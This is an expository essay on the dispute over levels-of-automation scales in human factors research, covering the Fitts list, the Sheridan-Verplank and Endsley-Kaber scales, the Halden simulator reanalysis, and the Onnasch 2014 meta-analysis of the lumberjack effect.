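# The dispute over whether levels-of-automation scales are valid, and what it means for military autonomy scales

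## What are levels of automation, and what are they for?

A level of automation is a rank on a scale that runs from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, have used such scales since the 1970s to describe autopilots, plant controllers, air traffic control tools and other systems that share a job with an operator. Engineers and regulators have a version for road vehicles. Armed forces have autonomy scales, which rank military or robotic systems by how independently of people they operate.

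Human-factors researchers disagree about how useful levels-of-automation scales are. Some treat a level as useful shorthand that can also help forecast how people will perform. Critics doubt that two people would give the same system the same level, or that the forecasts hold outside the laboratory. Some also reject the idea that a designer can divide a job between person and machine. The disagreement matters when officials use a scale to judge how much authority a weapon system has, meaning its permission and practical power to decide or act without a person making the decision.

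### The Fitts list

The idea of levels of automation came after that of function allocation, which means deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines. The founding document of function allocation is a report on air traffic control from the US National Research Council (1951), written by ten psychologists and edited by one of them, Paul Fitts of Ohio State University. They wanted a general account of what people do better than machines and vice versa, and they gave it in eleven statements.

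People, in their view, surpassed the machines of 1951 at:

- detecting small amounts of light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising and using flexible procedures
- storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgment

Machines surpassed people at:

- responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely
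- performing repetitive, routine tasks
- storing information briefly and then erasing it completely
- reasoning deductively, including computation
- doing many different things at once

Taken literally, Fitts's list implies that engineers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Fitts's group qualified this rule because they could not foresee what machines engineers would later build. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, judged the list well out of date because sensors and computers now outperform people at many of the things it listed as human strengths. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by making a list. Its best-known defenders, de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, argue that it captures the main regularity in what engineers automate, and that readers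 should judge it as a theory instead of a design procedure. Their defence is modest, since they concede that engineers cannot derive a design from the list.

In the rest of the chapter, which has received less attention, Fitts and his colleagues described four roles that people might have in a future system: none, under fully automatic control; monitoring automatic equipment; performing a few critical functions while machinery did most of the work; or controlling the traffic themselves with better displays and computers. These roles already form a rough scale of automation. The psychologists especially distrusted the monitoring role. People with little to do become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, and a controller cannot make good decisions in an emergency without having followed the traffic in the minutes before it. They concluded that, as a rule, machines should monitor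 people.

### Ten levels for one decision

The most widely cited scale came from underwater work. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely controlled vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot that could handle one-of-a-kind seabed jobs on its own. Designers therefore had to decide how much computer help to give a human operator, not just whether to automate the whole job.

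Sheridan and Verplank distinguished ten levels. Suppose an operator is in charge of an uncrewed aircraft that has to get around a storm:

1. The operator works out a route and hands it to the computer to fly.
2. The computer lists possible routes, and the operator picks one.
3. The computer lists routes and recommends one, which the operator may ignore.
4. The computer selects a single route, and the operator decides whether to use it.
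5. The computer selects a route and flies it if the operator approves.
6. The computer selects a route and flies it unless the operator stops it in time.
7. The computer selects and flies a route, then always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the same but reports only if the operator asks.
9. The computer does the same but reports only if its own programming calls for a report.
10. The computer determines whether the aircraft needs a new route at all and flies it without reference to the operator.

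Moving up a level changes different things at different points on the scale. Levels 2 to 4 differ in who proposes routes. Levels 5 and 6 concern the operator's consent, and doing nothing counts as refusing the route at level 5 but accepting it at level 6. At levels 7 to 9 the operator has no say beforehand, and the levels differ only in what the operator learns afterwards.

The wording of the scale has also changed, so a level number means little unless the writer names the version. Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on satellite ground systems, paraphrase the 1978 version, in which a computer at level 3 offers options and recommends one. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens reworded the scale in 2000. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human—Computer Configurations* (Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss, 2019) reproduces their version, in which the computer narrows the options to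 a few at level 3 and suggests a single one at level 4. The lowest level changed too. In the 1978 version, a person plans the task and the computer executes it, while in the 2000 version the computer gives no help. Sheridan's 2014 table for air traffic controllers has nine levels, and its level 9 is roughly the old level 10.

### Levels for separate parts of a task

All ten levels concern one decision and what follows from it. Mica Endsley and David Kaber built a scale that covers more of what operators do. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) sets out the whole scheme, and *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports an experimental test of it. The scheme divides the work into four functions. Monitoring means scanning displays to perceive the state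 of the system, generating means drawing up options or strategies, selecting means deciding on one, and implementing means carrying it out. The person, the computer, or both perform each function.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
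| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

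At level 5, the operator of the uncrewed aircraft and its computer both watch the weather and propose routes, the operator chooses one, and the computer flies it. At level 7, the operator still chooses, but only from the computer's routes. At level 8, the operator can again propose routes, but the computer chooses. Moving up a level can therefore return some work to the person. Part of the implementing goes back to the person between levels 3 and 4, and all of the selecting goes back between levels 6 and 7. Endsley and Kaber ordered the levels by judging each combination of roles as a whole.

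Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dropped the single ladder in their 2000 model. They divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A stage of automation is whichever of these parts the machine performs, and each stage gets its own level. The result is a profile. For the aircraft in the storm it might look like this:

| Stage | What the software does | What the operator does | Level |
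|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collects weather, terrain and traffic data and filters out most of it | Can call up the raw data | High |
| Analyzing information | Estimates fuel use and storm risk for each corridor | Checks the estimates and can correct them | Medium |
| Selecting an action | Displays every feasible route, unranked | Picks one | Low |
| Carrying out the action | Flies the route | Can take over | High |

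This aircraft is at level 2 on the 1978 scale, near the end where the human has the most control, because the operator picks the route. The profile shows how much that choice depends on data the operator has probably never looked at.

Researchers who want to compare whole systems have since combined the two dimensions into a degree of automation, a ranking in which higher levels and later stages both count as more automation. Upgrading the aircraft's software so that it also recommended a route would raise its degree of automation. But some pairs of systems can't be ranked this way. For example, one aircraft might fully automate analysis but give no help in choosing a route, while another automates analysis only lightly but does recommend a route. Ranking the first aircraft's higher level against the second's later stage would require a common unit for levels and stages, which nobody has.

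### What automation does to the operator

Designers once expected automation to reduce the operator's workload, the mental demand of a task, and it often does. Researchers measure workload by asking people to rate it or by giving them a second task and seeing how well they perform it.

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. An operator with good situation awareness knows where a storm is, understands that it closes the northern corridor, and expects an aircraft that turns south to run short of fuel. Kaber and Endsley measured it by freezing a simulation at random moments and asking people about all three parts.

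An operator is out of the loop when they have lost track of an automated process and are slow to detect problems or take over. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to the operator's removal from direct control. The consequences they list include poor vigilance, too much trust in the computer, less awareness of what the system is doing and loss of manual skill. In one of their examples, the autopilot of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific kept compensating for a failing engine. The pilot did not realise how serious the problem had become, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it close to the water.

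The classic account of why this happens is the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). It starts from a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. Usually their job becomes watching the automatic system and taking over when something goes wrong.

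Monitoring an automated process does not maintain the abilities an operator needs to take it over. Manual skill deteriorates without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. Operators learn how the plant behaves through use and feedback, and they recall that knowledge less easily when they seldom need it. They also need an up-to-date picture of the plant's state, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over in seconds doesn't have time to do this. Something has probably gone wrong by then too, so the takeover demands more skill than usual, even though the operator's skill has declined.

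Watching is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator to a problem, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. If engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator cannot check in real time that it is deciding correctly, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

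Bainbridge concluded that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by removing the easy parts, and that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. She did not show that automation always has this effect. She reasoned mostly from process control and aviation, and the experiments she reviewed were mixed: manual control gave better results on a single control loop, but an autopilot did better in a complex cockpit simulator. She also proposed remedies, including a short period of hands-on control in each shift and regular simulator practice.

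### Three claims for a scale

Kaber and Endsley hoped levels would help designers automate only part of a task and so avoid the problems of pushing people out of it. Engineers who automate everything the technology allows leave the operator a fragmented set of tasks. With a scale, a designer can look for an intermediate arrangement that uses the computer and keeps the person involved. Sheridan likewise thought the old argument over whether controllers and pilots should stay in the loop was really about which level to choose. The idea has spread into official guidance and well beyond aviation. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors design standard, includes a table of levels ordered from high to low. Mackeprang and colleagues used levels to plan software for annotating people's ideas, looking for the point where the annotations were good enough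 and the human effort still small.

People who use scales in these ways rely on up to three different claims, often without separating them.

One is that a scale describes systems consistently. If it does, two competent people with the same information about the uncrewed aircraft will give it the same level, or the same profile. The test is to have several people classify the same systems and count how often they agree.

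Another is that the scale has predictive validity, meaning that a system's place on it correctly predicts human or joint performance. Most such predictions distinguish routine performance (how well person and machine do together when the automation works as intended) from failure performance (how well the person copes when the automation stops, errs or meets a case it cannot handle). The best-known prediction, the lumberjack effect, is that more automation improves routine performance and worsens failure performance. Only observations of people at work, in experiments or in the field, can confirm it.

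The most ambitious claim is that a scale can show designers or regulators which level of automation they should choose. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens offered their model partly for this purpose. In Mackeprang and colleagues' summary, a designer considers possible levels at each stage, assesses the likely effects on human performance, weighs other criteria such as reliability, safety and operating cost, and then recommends an upper and a lower bound.

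The dispute over levels of automation is about all three claims, and evidence for one does not establish another. Raters could agree perfectly on the color of every aircraft in a fleet, but knowing the color would not help anyone predict how the operators will perform. Likewise, a successful prediction in the laboratory does not show that raters can classify real systems. Experimenters build their conditions to differ in known ways and label them in advance, so they never have to assign a level to a finished product with dozens of modes. Prediction does depend partly on agreement, because nobody can use an aircraft's level to predict how its operators will perform if raters cannot agree on that level.

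Even a sound forecast does not settle which level to choose. Suppose a higher level brings a gain *g* on every flight where the automation works and an extra loss *L* on every flight where it fails, and that it fails on a fraction *p* of flights. The higher level is better on average if (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pL*. With one failure in a thousand flights, it is better as long as the extra loss is less than 999 times the routine gain. An experiment might help to estimate *g* and part of *L*, but *p* depends on the particular system and where people use it, and *L* also depends on what the aircraft carries and who is underneath it.

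Even before a designer considers costs, results can conflict. When a computer took over the selection of options in Endsley and Kaber's experiment, workload fell and situation awareness rose, but joint performance improved only slightly. Whether that favours automating the choice depends on what the designer wants to achieve. In a published reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning, two critics of the scales, likewise treated the evidence for the models' predictions as separate from the models' relevance to design. They agreed with Kaber that models built on human information processing may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, which would explain why the predictions so often differ from real-life observations.

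## Can a system be given one level?

We need a rule for deciding which of two systems is more automated before we can check whether two people would give a system the same level. The most explicit rule comes from Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014), who pooled 18 experiments to test for the lumberjack effect and concluded that the data supported it. Each experiment compared at least two versions of some automation, in fields as different as process control and aviation. To combine the experiments, Onnasch's group had to decide which version in each had the higher degree of automation.

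They used three postulates, all of which assume that the two systems are otherwise alike:

- A higher level of automation is more automation.
- Automation of a later stage is more automation.
- It follows that higher levels combined with a greater number of automated stages are more automation.

They illustrated the postulates with four kinds of comparison, which the uncrewed aircraft in the storm can stand in for here:

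| Case | Aircraft A | Aircraft B | More automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure levels | Low automation of analysis | High automation of analysis | B |
| Pure stages | High automation of analysis | High automation of route selection | B |
| Aggregation | Low automation of analysis | High automation of route selection | B |
| Confound | High automation of analysis | Low automation of route selection | Neither |

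Settling the case where levels and stages are confounded requires a common unit for both, and Onnasch's group was not confident that one existed or could be built. They reported that none of their 18 experiments required comparing levels with stages.

Few people would dispute the postulate about levels, but the one about stages is more of a stipulation. Suppose one aircraft's only automation is an autopilot that flies headings typed in by the operator, and another's only automation is software that filters weather data. Under the stage postulate, the aircraft with the autopilot is more automated, because flying the route comes after gathering information. Onnasch's group defended their rules as the ones researchers already apply, often without stating them, and noted that systems in the literature that automate a later stage usually automate the earlier ones too. The postulate is hardly needed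 to rank those systems, since the more automated version does everything the other does and more.

The postulates do not always reproduce the order of a published scale. Between levels 3 and 4 of Endsley and Kaber's scale, and again between levels 6 and 7, the computer takes on more of an earlier function and returns some of a later one to the human, which is the confound case. Endsley and Kaber's test of the scale is one of the 18 experiments. This seems to contradict the statement that none of them involved a confound, unless Onnasch's group matched the functions to the stages differently.

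One member of the group did the ranking and two others checked it. Checking would catch slips, but it does not show that outsiders working separately would have produced the same ranks.

### How often two profiles can be ordered

An original calculation, not a published result, illustrates roughly how common the confound is. If each of the four stages can be set to manual, low or high, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible profiles and 81 × 80 / 2 = 3,240 pairs of different profiles.

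Under a strict rule, one system outranks another only if it is at least as automated at every stage and more automated at one or more. With three possible settings per stage, two systems can have nine combinations at a single stage, and the first system is at least as automated as the second in six of them. Over four stages, that makes 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. Removing the 81 in which the two profiles are identical leaves 1,215 pairs that the rule can order, or 37.5% of the 3,240 possible pairs of different profiles.

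The postulate about later stages orders some further pairs. For example, it ranks an aircraft with high automation only in flying the route above one with high automation only in gathering information, although neither is at least as automated as the other at every stage. If swapping a higher setting at an earlier stage with a lower setting at a later one always counts as an increase, and such swaps can be chained with ordinary increases, the number of ordered pairs rises to 2,226.

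| Stages described | Profiles | Pairs | Ordered by the strict rule | Ordered if later stages also count for more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 (100%) | 3 (100%) |
| 2 | 9 | 36 | 27 (75%) | 32 (89%) |
| 3 | 27 | 351 | 189 (54%) | 274 (78%) |
| 4 | 81 | 3,240 | 1,215 (37.5%) | 2,226 (69%) |

A fuller description makes systems harder to rank, and so do finer settings. With ten settings per stage, the strict rule ranks only about 18% of pairs. A single ladder like the 1978 scale avoids this problem by describing only one decision.

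These percentages treat every profile as equally likely, so they are not estimates for real equipment. Designers who automate the choice of an action have usually automated some of the information gathering first, so real systems probably cluster in profiles that are easier to order. But even under the generous rule, a third of the possible pairs remain unordered, so anyone who wants to put a varied collection of systems on one scale needs an argument that such pairs will not come up.

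### Six scenarios at Halden

Counting profiles assumes that someone can assign a setting to each stage. A nuclear simulator study in Norway let researchers compare experts' classifications with a record of what the machinery did. The Halden Reactor Project's laboratory dates from 1983, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Virtual projects at Halden*, and its simulators included NORS, a full-scope model of a plant. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 talk, Jamieson and Skraaning described their reanalysis of a 1998 experiment on NORS.

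The 1998 experiment assumed that automation and the work around it affect each other in real life, so varying one while holding the other fixed would give artificial results. The experimenters therefore used a range of realistic scenarios rather than varying the automation within one. They sorted the scenarios by level of automation (high or low) and complexity (high or low), and adjusted them to fit these categories. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer developed and classified six test scenarios. This kept the work realistic, but because high and low automation were tested in different scenarios, any difference in results could have come from the scenarios rather than the automation.

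Jamieson and Skraaning wondered whether the experts could have been wrong. To find out, they looked for technical criteria that would confirm the classifications or replace them. The plant had five kinds of automatic device:

- interlocks, which block actions in safety-critical situations
- controllers, which regulate things like power level, temperature and pressure
- limitations, which keep operating values within set bounds
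- protections, which do the same for safety-critical values
- programs, which switch groups of components on or off in a set sequence

For each scenario, they had data on how many devices were involved, how long the devices were active, and the manual replacements, where operators did the work by hand. They used these data to build several indexes. One added up the activities of controllers, protections and programs and subtracted the manual replacements. Another did the subtraction with durations. Others combined frequency with duration, ignored the manual work, or scored controllers, protections and programs separately.

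The indexes gave widely different results and did not match the experts' classifications. Almost any classification of the scenarios was possible, depending on the index.

If a controller runs for an hour in one scenario and a program runs ten times for ten seconds each in another, the second scenario is ten times as automated by number of activations, but the first is 36 times as automated by duration. The idea of a level gives an analyst no basis for choosing between these measures. A scenario may also score high on either measure simply because a lot has gone wrong and triggered its protections.

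Jamieson and Skraaning offered what they called a pessimistic interpretation, that level of automation and taskwork seem inseparable in real life and that the level may be an abstraction with no root in reality. The study supports the first claim better than the second. With only six scenarios, an analyst who tries many indexes should expect them to produce conflicting orders. The experts also classified the scenarios as a team, so nobody knows whether they would have agreed working separately. They may have been judging something that device logs do not capture, such as who was making the important decisions. The reanalysis does show that even people with a complete simulator record and no commercial reason to prefer one answer could not settle the matter with the obvious physical measurements.

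In some settings raters do agree. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) surveyed how much autonomy software developers would accept from AI in their work and sorted the answers into levels. To check the sorting, two researchers independently re-coded 67 of the 448 sets of responses. Overall agreement among the two researchers and the original classification was 0.93 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement between the two researchers was 0.94 on a weighted kappa, a similar statistic that here penalises a one-level disagreement much less than a three-level one.

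That is strong agreement, and it rules out the view that people can never apply levels consistently. But the raters were reading short statements about how much a person wanted a machine to do. Someone who writes that the AI may draft code but must not merge it has already done most of the classifying. A power plant comes with no such statement. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, the same two critics, Jamieson and Skraaning, say that the mixture of protections, controllers, scripts, routines and programs in the process industries makes assigning levels speculative.

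### Miller's objection to cutting the space into steps

Better measurements might one day settle the Halden classifications, but Christopher Miller (2018) raised a problem they would not solve. The ways people and automation can share work vary continuously and along many dimensions. A scale divides this range into blocks, which encourages users to treat everything within a block as the same. The description then omits any differences within a block, including some that may affect how well a person works with the machine.

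Miller's counterexample was an e-mail filter. Suppose it deletes messages that carry known viruses without telling anyone, moves likely spam to a folder that the user can open, and puts a warning on doubtful messages it leaves in the inbox. On the 1978 scale, the silent deletions are near level 9 or 10. The spam folder is close to level 8, where the computer reports only if asked, and the warnings are around level 3 or 4. One could label the filter by its highest level, which might apply to one message in a thousand, or by its most common level, which would hide the deletions.

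Miller argued that giving each stage its own level would also misrepresent the filter. All three of its behaviors belong to the same stage, selecting an action, so a profile would have to give them a single level. A level also leaves out the user's habits. With the same software, someone who looks through the spam folder every morning will find a misfiled job offer that someone who never opens the folder will miss.

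Miller still accepted that dividing a continuum into categories can be very productive when it removes detail that obscures an underlying relationship. Doctors, for example, divide blood pressure into normal and high. This discards information, but they know enough about the effects of high pressure to put the line somewhere useful. Kaber (2019) summarised the point similarly in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*: levels can reveal some causal links between features of automation and human performance, but they leave out details that a designer needs. Miller's objection was that researchers do not yet know which details they can safely discard, so they need better models of how people and automation interact before they can draw good levels.

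Christopher Wickens, one of Onnasch's co-authors, took a more favorable view of levels. In Kaber's summary, Wickens holds that degree of automation emerges when researchers apply stages and levels together, and that the model needs both simplifying and elaborating to account for discontinuities in how people respond. This suggests a partial answer to Miller. If people cope about equally well over a range of designs and then do much worse once the machine starts choosing actions, a line drawn at that point loses little information that matters for performance. But this answer depends on experiments finding the drop at the same point for different tasks, and it would justify only one or two lines, far fewer than a ten-level scale needs.

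### Comparisons within an experiment and between systems

Defenders of levels also reply, more generally, that an ordinal scale, which gives an order but no distances, requires much less than the critics suppose. Within each experiment, Onnasch's group ranked the versions by how automated they were, starting at 0 for manual performance, and tested whether performance rose or fell with rank. They then averaged the resulting correlations across the experiments. They did not need to know how automated any system was in absolute terms, or whether rank 2 in a study of pilots involved more automation than rank 2 in a study of students running a simulated process.

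The reply is a good one for its purpose, because two versions of the same software, used for the same task on the same displays, nearly meet the condition that everything else be alike. Even the critics Jamieson and Skraaning have worked this way. In two 2002 experiments on computerised procedures for nuclear operators, they profiled the versions by stage and used the profiles to order them by degree of automation. They later applied the ranking method of Onnasch's group to their own data, though they said they had lingering questions about whether the method could support conclusions about performance, workload or situation awareness.

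The condition failed in Halden's 1998 experiment even though all six scenarios ran on one simulator in one laboratory. The tasks differed along with the automation, so ranking the scenarios by level of automation became a matter of opinion.

The condition almost never holds between finished products. If one experiment gives rank 1 to a system that recommends a route, and another gives rank 2 to a system that highlights storms, the system with less automation has the higher number. Buyers, regulators and accident investigators usually have to compare systems like these, made by different companies for different jobs, with no manual version of either to serve as rank 0, so the order within each experiment doesn't help them.

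The range of functions a system covers also makes it hard to assign a single level. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) calls this range the system's scope, separates it from the level of autonomy, and points out that one can come at the expense of the other. Added functions may include some that the system cannot perform without help. An aircraft that can only fly back to base, but does so unaided, could therefore get a higher level than one that plans whole missions but asks for approval at each step. Most people would hesitate to call the first aircraft more automated without saying in what respect.

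People who classify real products avoid these difficulties by adopting a convention. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, a review of robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, gave each one a level from 0 to 5 based on its most autonomous capability. Two readers of the same manual could probably apply that rule and get the same answer. But a robot that makes one cut on its own and leaves the rest of the operation to the surgeon gets the same level as one that makes every cut on its own, so the level may have little to do with how the surgeon spends the operation.

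Engineers can also simplify classification by leaving out the awkward cases. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the levels of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body, exclude automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both help control the car's motion. As a result, two cars at the same level may differ in whether they will brake by themselves for a pedestrian.

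Another option is to stop using a single number. TRL's *Connected Autonomous Plant Autonomous Capability Framework* surveyed other industries to design levels for construction machinery, and found that carmakers used one combined scale while aviation kept the stages separate. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends that hospitals describe a robot's autonomy on four dimensions: the robot's abilities, the kind of advice the AI gives, how long the work can run without someone stepping in, and which people set the goals, approve risky steps and answer for the result. It argues that a single label can hide important differences on these points.

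Separate scales for stages or functions would also suit cockpits, where several airlines gave up rigid levels because pilots combine the automatic features in too many ways. Jamieson and Skraaning are wary of adding scales, however, because each one makes the description of a particular system more accurate but leaves fewer other systems that match it. They warn that with enough scales, the theory would describe only one-off arrangements, and designers could no longer use results from one system to predict how people will manage with another.

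## Do higher levels predict performance in laboratory experiments?

Within a single experiment, researchers can usually agree on which version of a machine is more automated, so they can test the scales' predictions. They have paid most attention to the lumberjack effect, named after a saying about trees: "the higher they are, the farther they fall." This is the predicted trade-off in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails.

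The reasoning is that as a machine does more, the operator's workload falls, so they turn to other things and gradually lose situation awareness of the automated task. The loss does no harm until the machine stops and the operator has to take over.

Designers also need to know how failure performance changes as automation increases. If it held steady until the machine was doing nearly everything and then dropped, a designer could automate up to just before the drop with almost no loss. That would not be possible if failure performance fell a little with every step.

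In an early experiment, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people an expert system to help with a navigation task and then made the system fail. People took longer to decide once they were on their own again, and those with low situation awareness were the slowest. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that the largest loss was in a group whose expert system acted with the person's consent. Endsley and Kiris's results encouraged the view that medium levels of automation are best, because they keep the person involved.

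Other experiments did not fit this pattern. In 2002 Lorenz and colleagues compared two aids for managing faults in a simulated process. One diagnosed the fault and recommended a response, and the other also carried out the response unless the operator vetoed it. People who had used the more automated aid coped better when the automation failed completely, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. But Manzey and colleagues point out that the veto period gave them a fixed amount of time to check, and that everyone was improving with practice, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

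### How the 2014 meta-analysis worked

Single experiments like these are usually too small to answer the question, so Onnasch's group pooled 18 of them. For failure performance, the group counted only cases where the automation had worked reliably for a period and then failed completely, leaving people to do the task by hand. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a fairly complex system, but even they called the selection criteria reasonable.

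The experiments had measured very different things, such as the time taken to find a fault or the accuracy of a decision, and few had reported the size of their effects in a form that could be combined. Onnasch's group therefore ranked the results as well as the degrees of automation:

1. They ranked the versions in each experiment by result. Two versions got different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant at the 5% level. Otherwise they tied.
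2. They calculated the correlation between these ranks and the ranks for automation, using a statistic called Kendall's tau.
3. They averaged the correlations across experiments and used a t test to check whether the average differed from zero in the predicted direction.

Kendall's tau compares the versions two at a time. Let *C* be the number of pairs in which the more automated version has the higher result, *D* the number in which it has the lower result, *T* the number of pairs with tied results and *N* the number of pairs altogether. If no two versions tie on automation, then

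τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*N*(*N* − *T*)).

It runs from −1, where every step up in automation lowers the result, to +1, where every step raises it.

The experiment by Manzey and colleagues, one of the 18, shows how this works. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, the students had to find the fault, order the right repair and keep the oxygen level steady in the meantime. One group worked by hand throughout. The other three groups worked by hand, then with an aid for three 40-minute blocks, then by hand again. Their aids differed in how much they did:

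| What the aid did | Automation rank | Failure performance rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed the fault | 1 | 2.5 |
| Diagnosed the fault and listed what to do | 2 | 2.5 |
| Diagnosed the fault, listed what to do and did it once the student agreed | 3 | 1 |

After returning to manual control, the first two groups of students kept the oxygen steadier than they had at the start, while the group that had used the most automated aid did slightly worse than before. The first two aids therefore tie and the third ranks last. Of the three pairs of aids, one is tied, and in the other two the more automated aid has the worse result. This gives τ = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) = −.82, the value Onnasch's group published for this experiment.

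The −.82 does not show how fragile the finding was, because an overwhelming difference in the same direction would have produced the same number. Manzey and colleagues called the signs of an effect weak. The effect appeared in the students' control of the oxygen but not in how quickly or accurately they diagnosed faults, and the researchers tested it by merging the two less automated groups and comparing them with the third.

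### The results

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ | Direction in single experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | 12 positive, 3 zero, 1 negative |
| Failure performance | 9 | −.34 | 5 negative, 3 at or near zero, 1 positive |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 | 6 negative, 4 zero, 2 positive |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | 5 negative, 4 zero, 2 positive |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, since a negative correlation for workload means that people found the task easier. The benefit to routine performance is the most consistent. Only one experiment, on routing uncrewed aircraft, found the opposite, with a correlation of −.82.

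The other results vary much more. The nine correlations for failure performance run from −1 to +.33. In two experiments, people reported considerably more workload with more automation (+.80 and +.91), perhaps because supervising automation also takes effort. The strongest loss of situation awareness, a correlation of −1, was in a then unpublished experiment on controlling a robotic arm, apparently the one that Li, Wickens and colleagues later published. That experiment also had the largest routine benefit and the largest fall in workload, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

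Onnasch's group wrote that the results "fairly conclusively confirm" the effect. This is fair for routine performance but too strong for the rest. The group used one-tailed tests, which count only evidence in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would have raised the p value from .031 to about .06 for failure performance, and from .049 to about .10 for situation awareness. One-tailed tests suit cases where a result in the opposite direction would be uninteresting or impossible, but earlier experiments had already found results in the opposite direction.

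The evidence that people find more automated systems less demanding is only suggestive, and it is weaker than the paper reports. The paper gives a p value of .056 for workload, but its t statistic of −1.28 from 12 experiments corresponds to a one-tailed p of about .11. The t statistic also falls short of the critical value printed just above it in the same table.

### What the ranks leave out

Manual control counts as rank 0, so a correlation can reflect the difference between some automation and none. Suppose three versions of an aid all beat manual control but perform equally well. Of the six pairs of conditions, three favor the more automated one and three are ties, so τ = 3 / √(6 × 3) = +.71. That looks like strong evidence for levels, even though the level made no difference among the three versions. The average of +.51 for routine performance therefore mixes the undisputed finding that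 automation helps with the finding that more of it helps more.

Something like this seems to have happened with situation awareness in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues. Near the end of the automated blocks, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time. Thirteen of the 14 students working by hand diagnosed that fault correctly. In the three aided groups, from least to most automated, 43%, 50% and 36% followed the wrong diagnosis, and these differences were not significant. Onnasch's group treated such errors as signs of lost situation awareness, and their value for the experiment is −.71, exactly what the coding gives when manual control does better than three aids that do not differ.

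Onnasch's group suggested that poor situation awareness explains poor performance when automation fails. But some studies in the meta-analysis inferred poor awareness from an operator's failure to catch the automation's mistake, which partly builds in a link between the two. Others avoided this problem by measuring awareness directly, for example by freezing a simulation and questioning the operator. The students' behaviour also shows how hard it is to infer awareness from what people do. Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. They had spent no longer on each reading than usual, as if they had looked without taking it in.

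Kendall's tau also tests only whether results rise or fall as automation increases. If people do best at a medium level and equally badly at both ends, the correlation is zero, just as it would be if automation made no difference. Tau can also miss a harm that comes from automating one part of a task. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber's ten-level test, people recovered worse from a failure when the computer had been implementing the actions. The computer does not do steadily more of the implementing as the levels of that scale rise, and the experiment's correlation for failure performance in the meta-analysis is +.03.

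Treating every nonsignificant difference as a tie also loses information. With 14 students in a group, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance, and Onnasch and colleagues acknowledged that they may have underestimated some trends as a result. The ranks also ignore the size of significant differences, so a version moves up whether it helped people find a fault eight seconds sooner or avert a disaster. The average gives every experiment equal weight, regardless of how many people took part. An experiment with only two versions can only score −1, 0 or +1, so it is especially likely to pull the average toward an extreme.

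A designer weighing gains against losses most needs to know their sizes, which are missing. A correlation of −.34 means only that performance when automation fails tends to get worse at higher levels, which could mean a few seconds' delay or a crash.

In 14 of the 18 experiments the participants were students. They had usually practised for hours rather than years, so the experiments could not show what happens to skills built up over a career. Onnasch's group compared students with other participants, and single tasks with multiple tasks, and found no clear difference in the trade-off. They also looked at whether better displays of what the automation was doing made failures less harmful. They found no such effect, but with so few experiments they were reluctant to conclude that displays don't matter.

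### Where does the cost appear?

The most useful claim in the meta-analysis for designers is that the trade-off becomes much steeper when automation goes from helping people analyze a situation to helping them select an action. Onnasch's group separately analyzed six experiments that compared automation on both sides of this boundary. In those experiments, the correlation with routine performance rose to +.68, and the correlation with failure performance fell to −.90.

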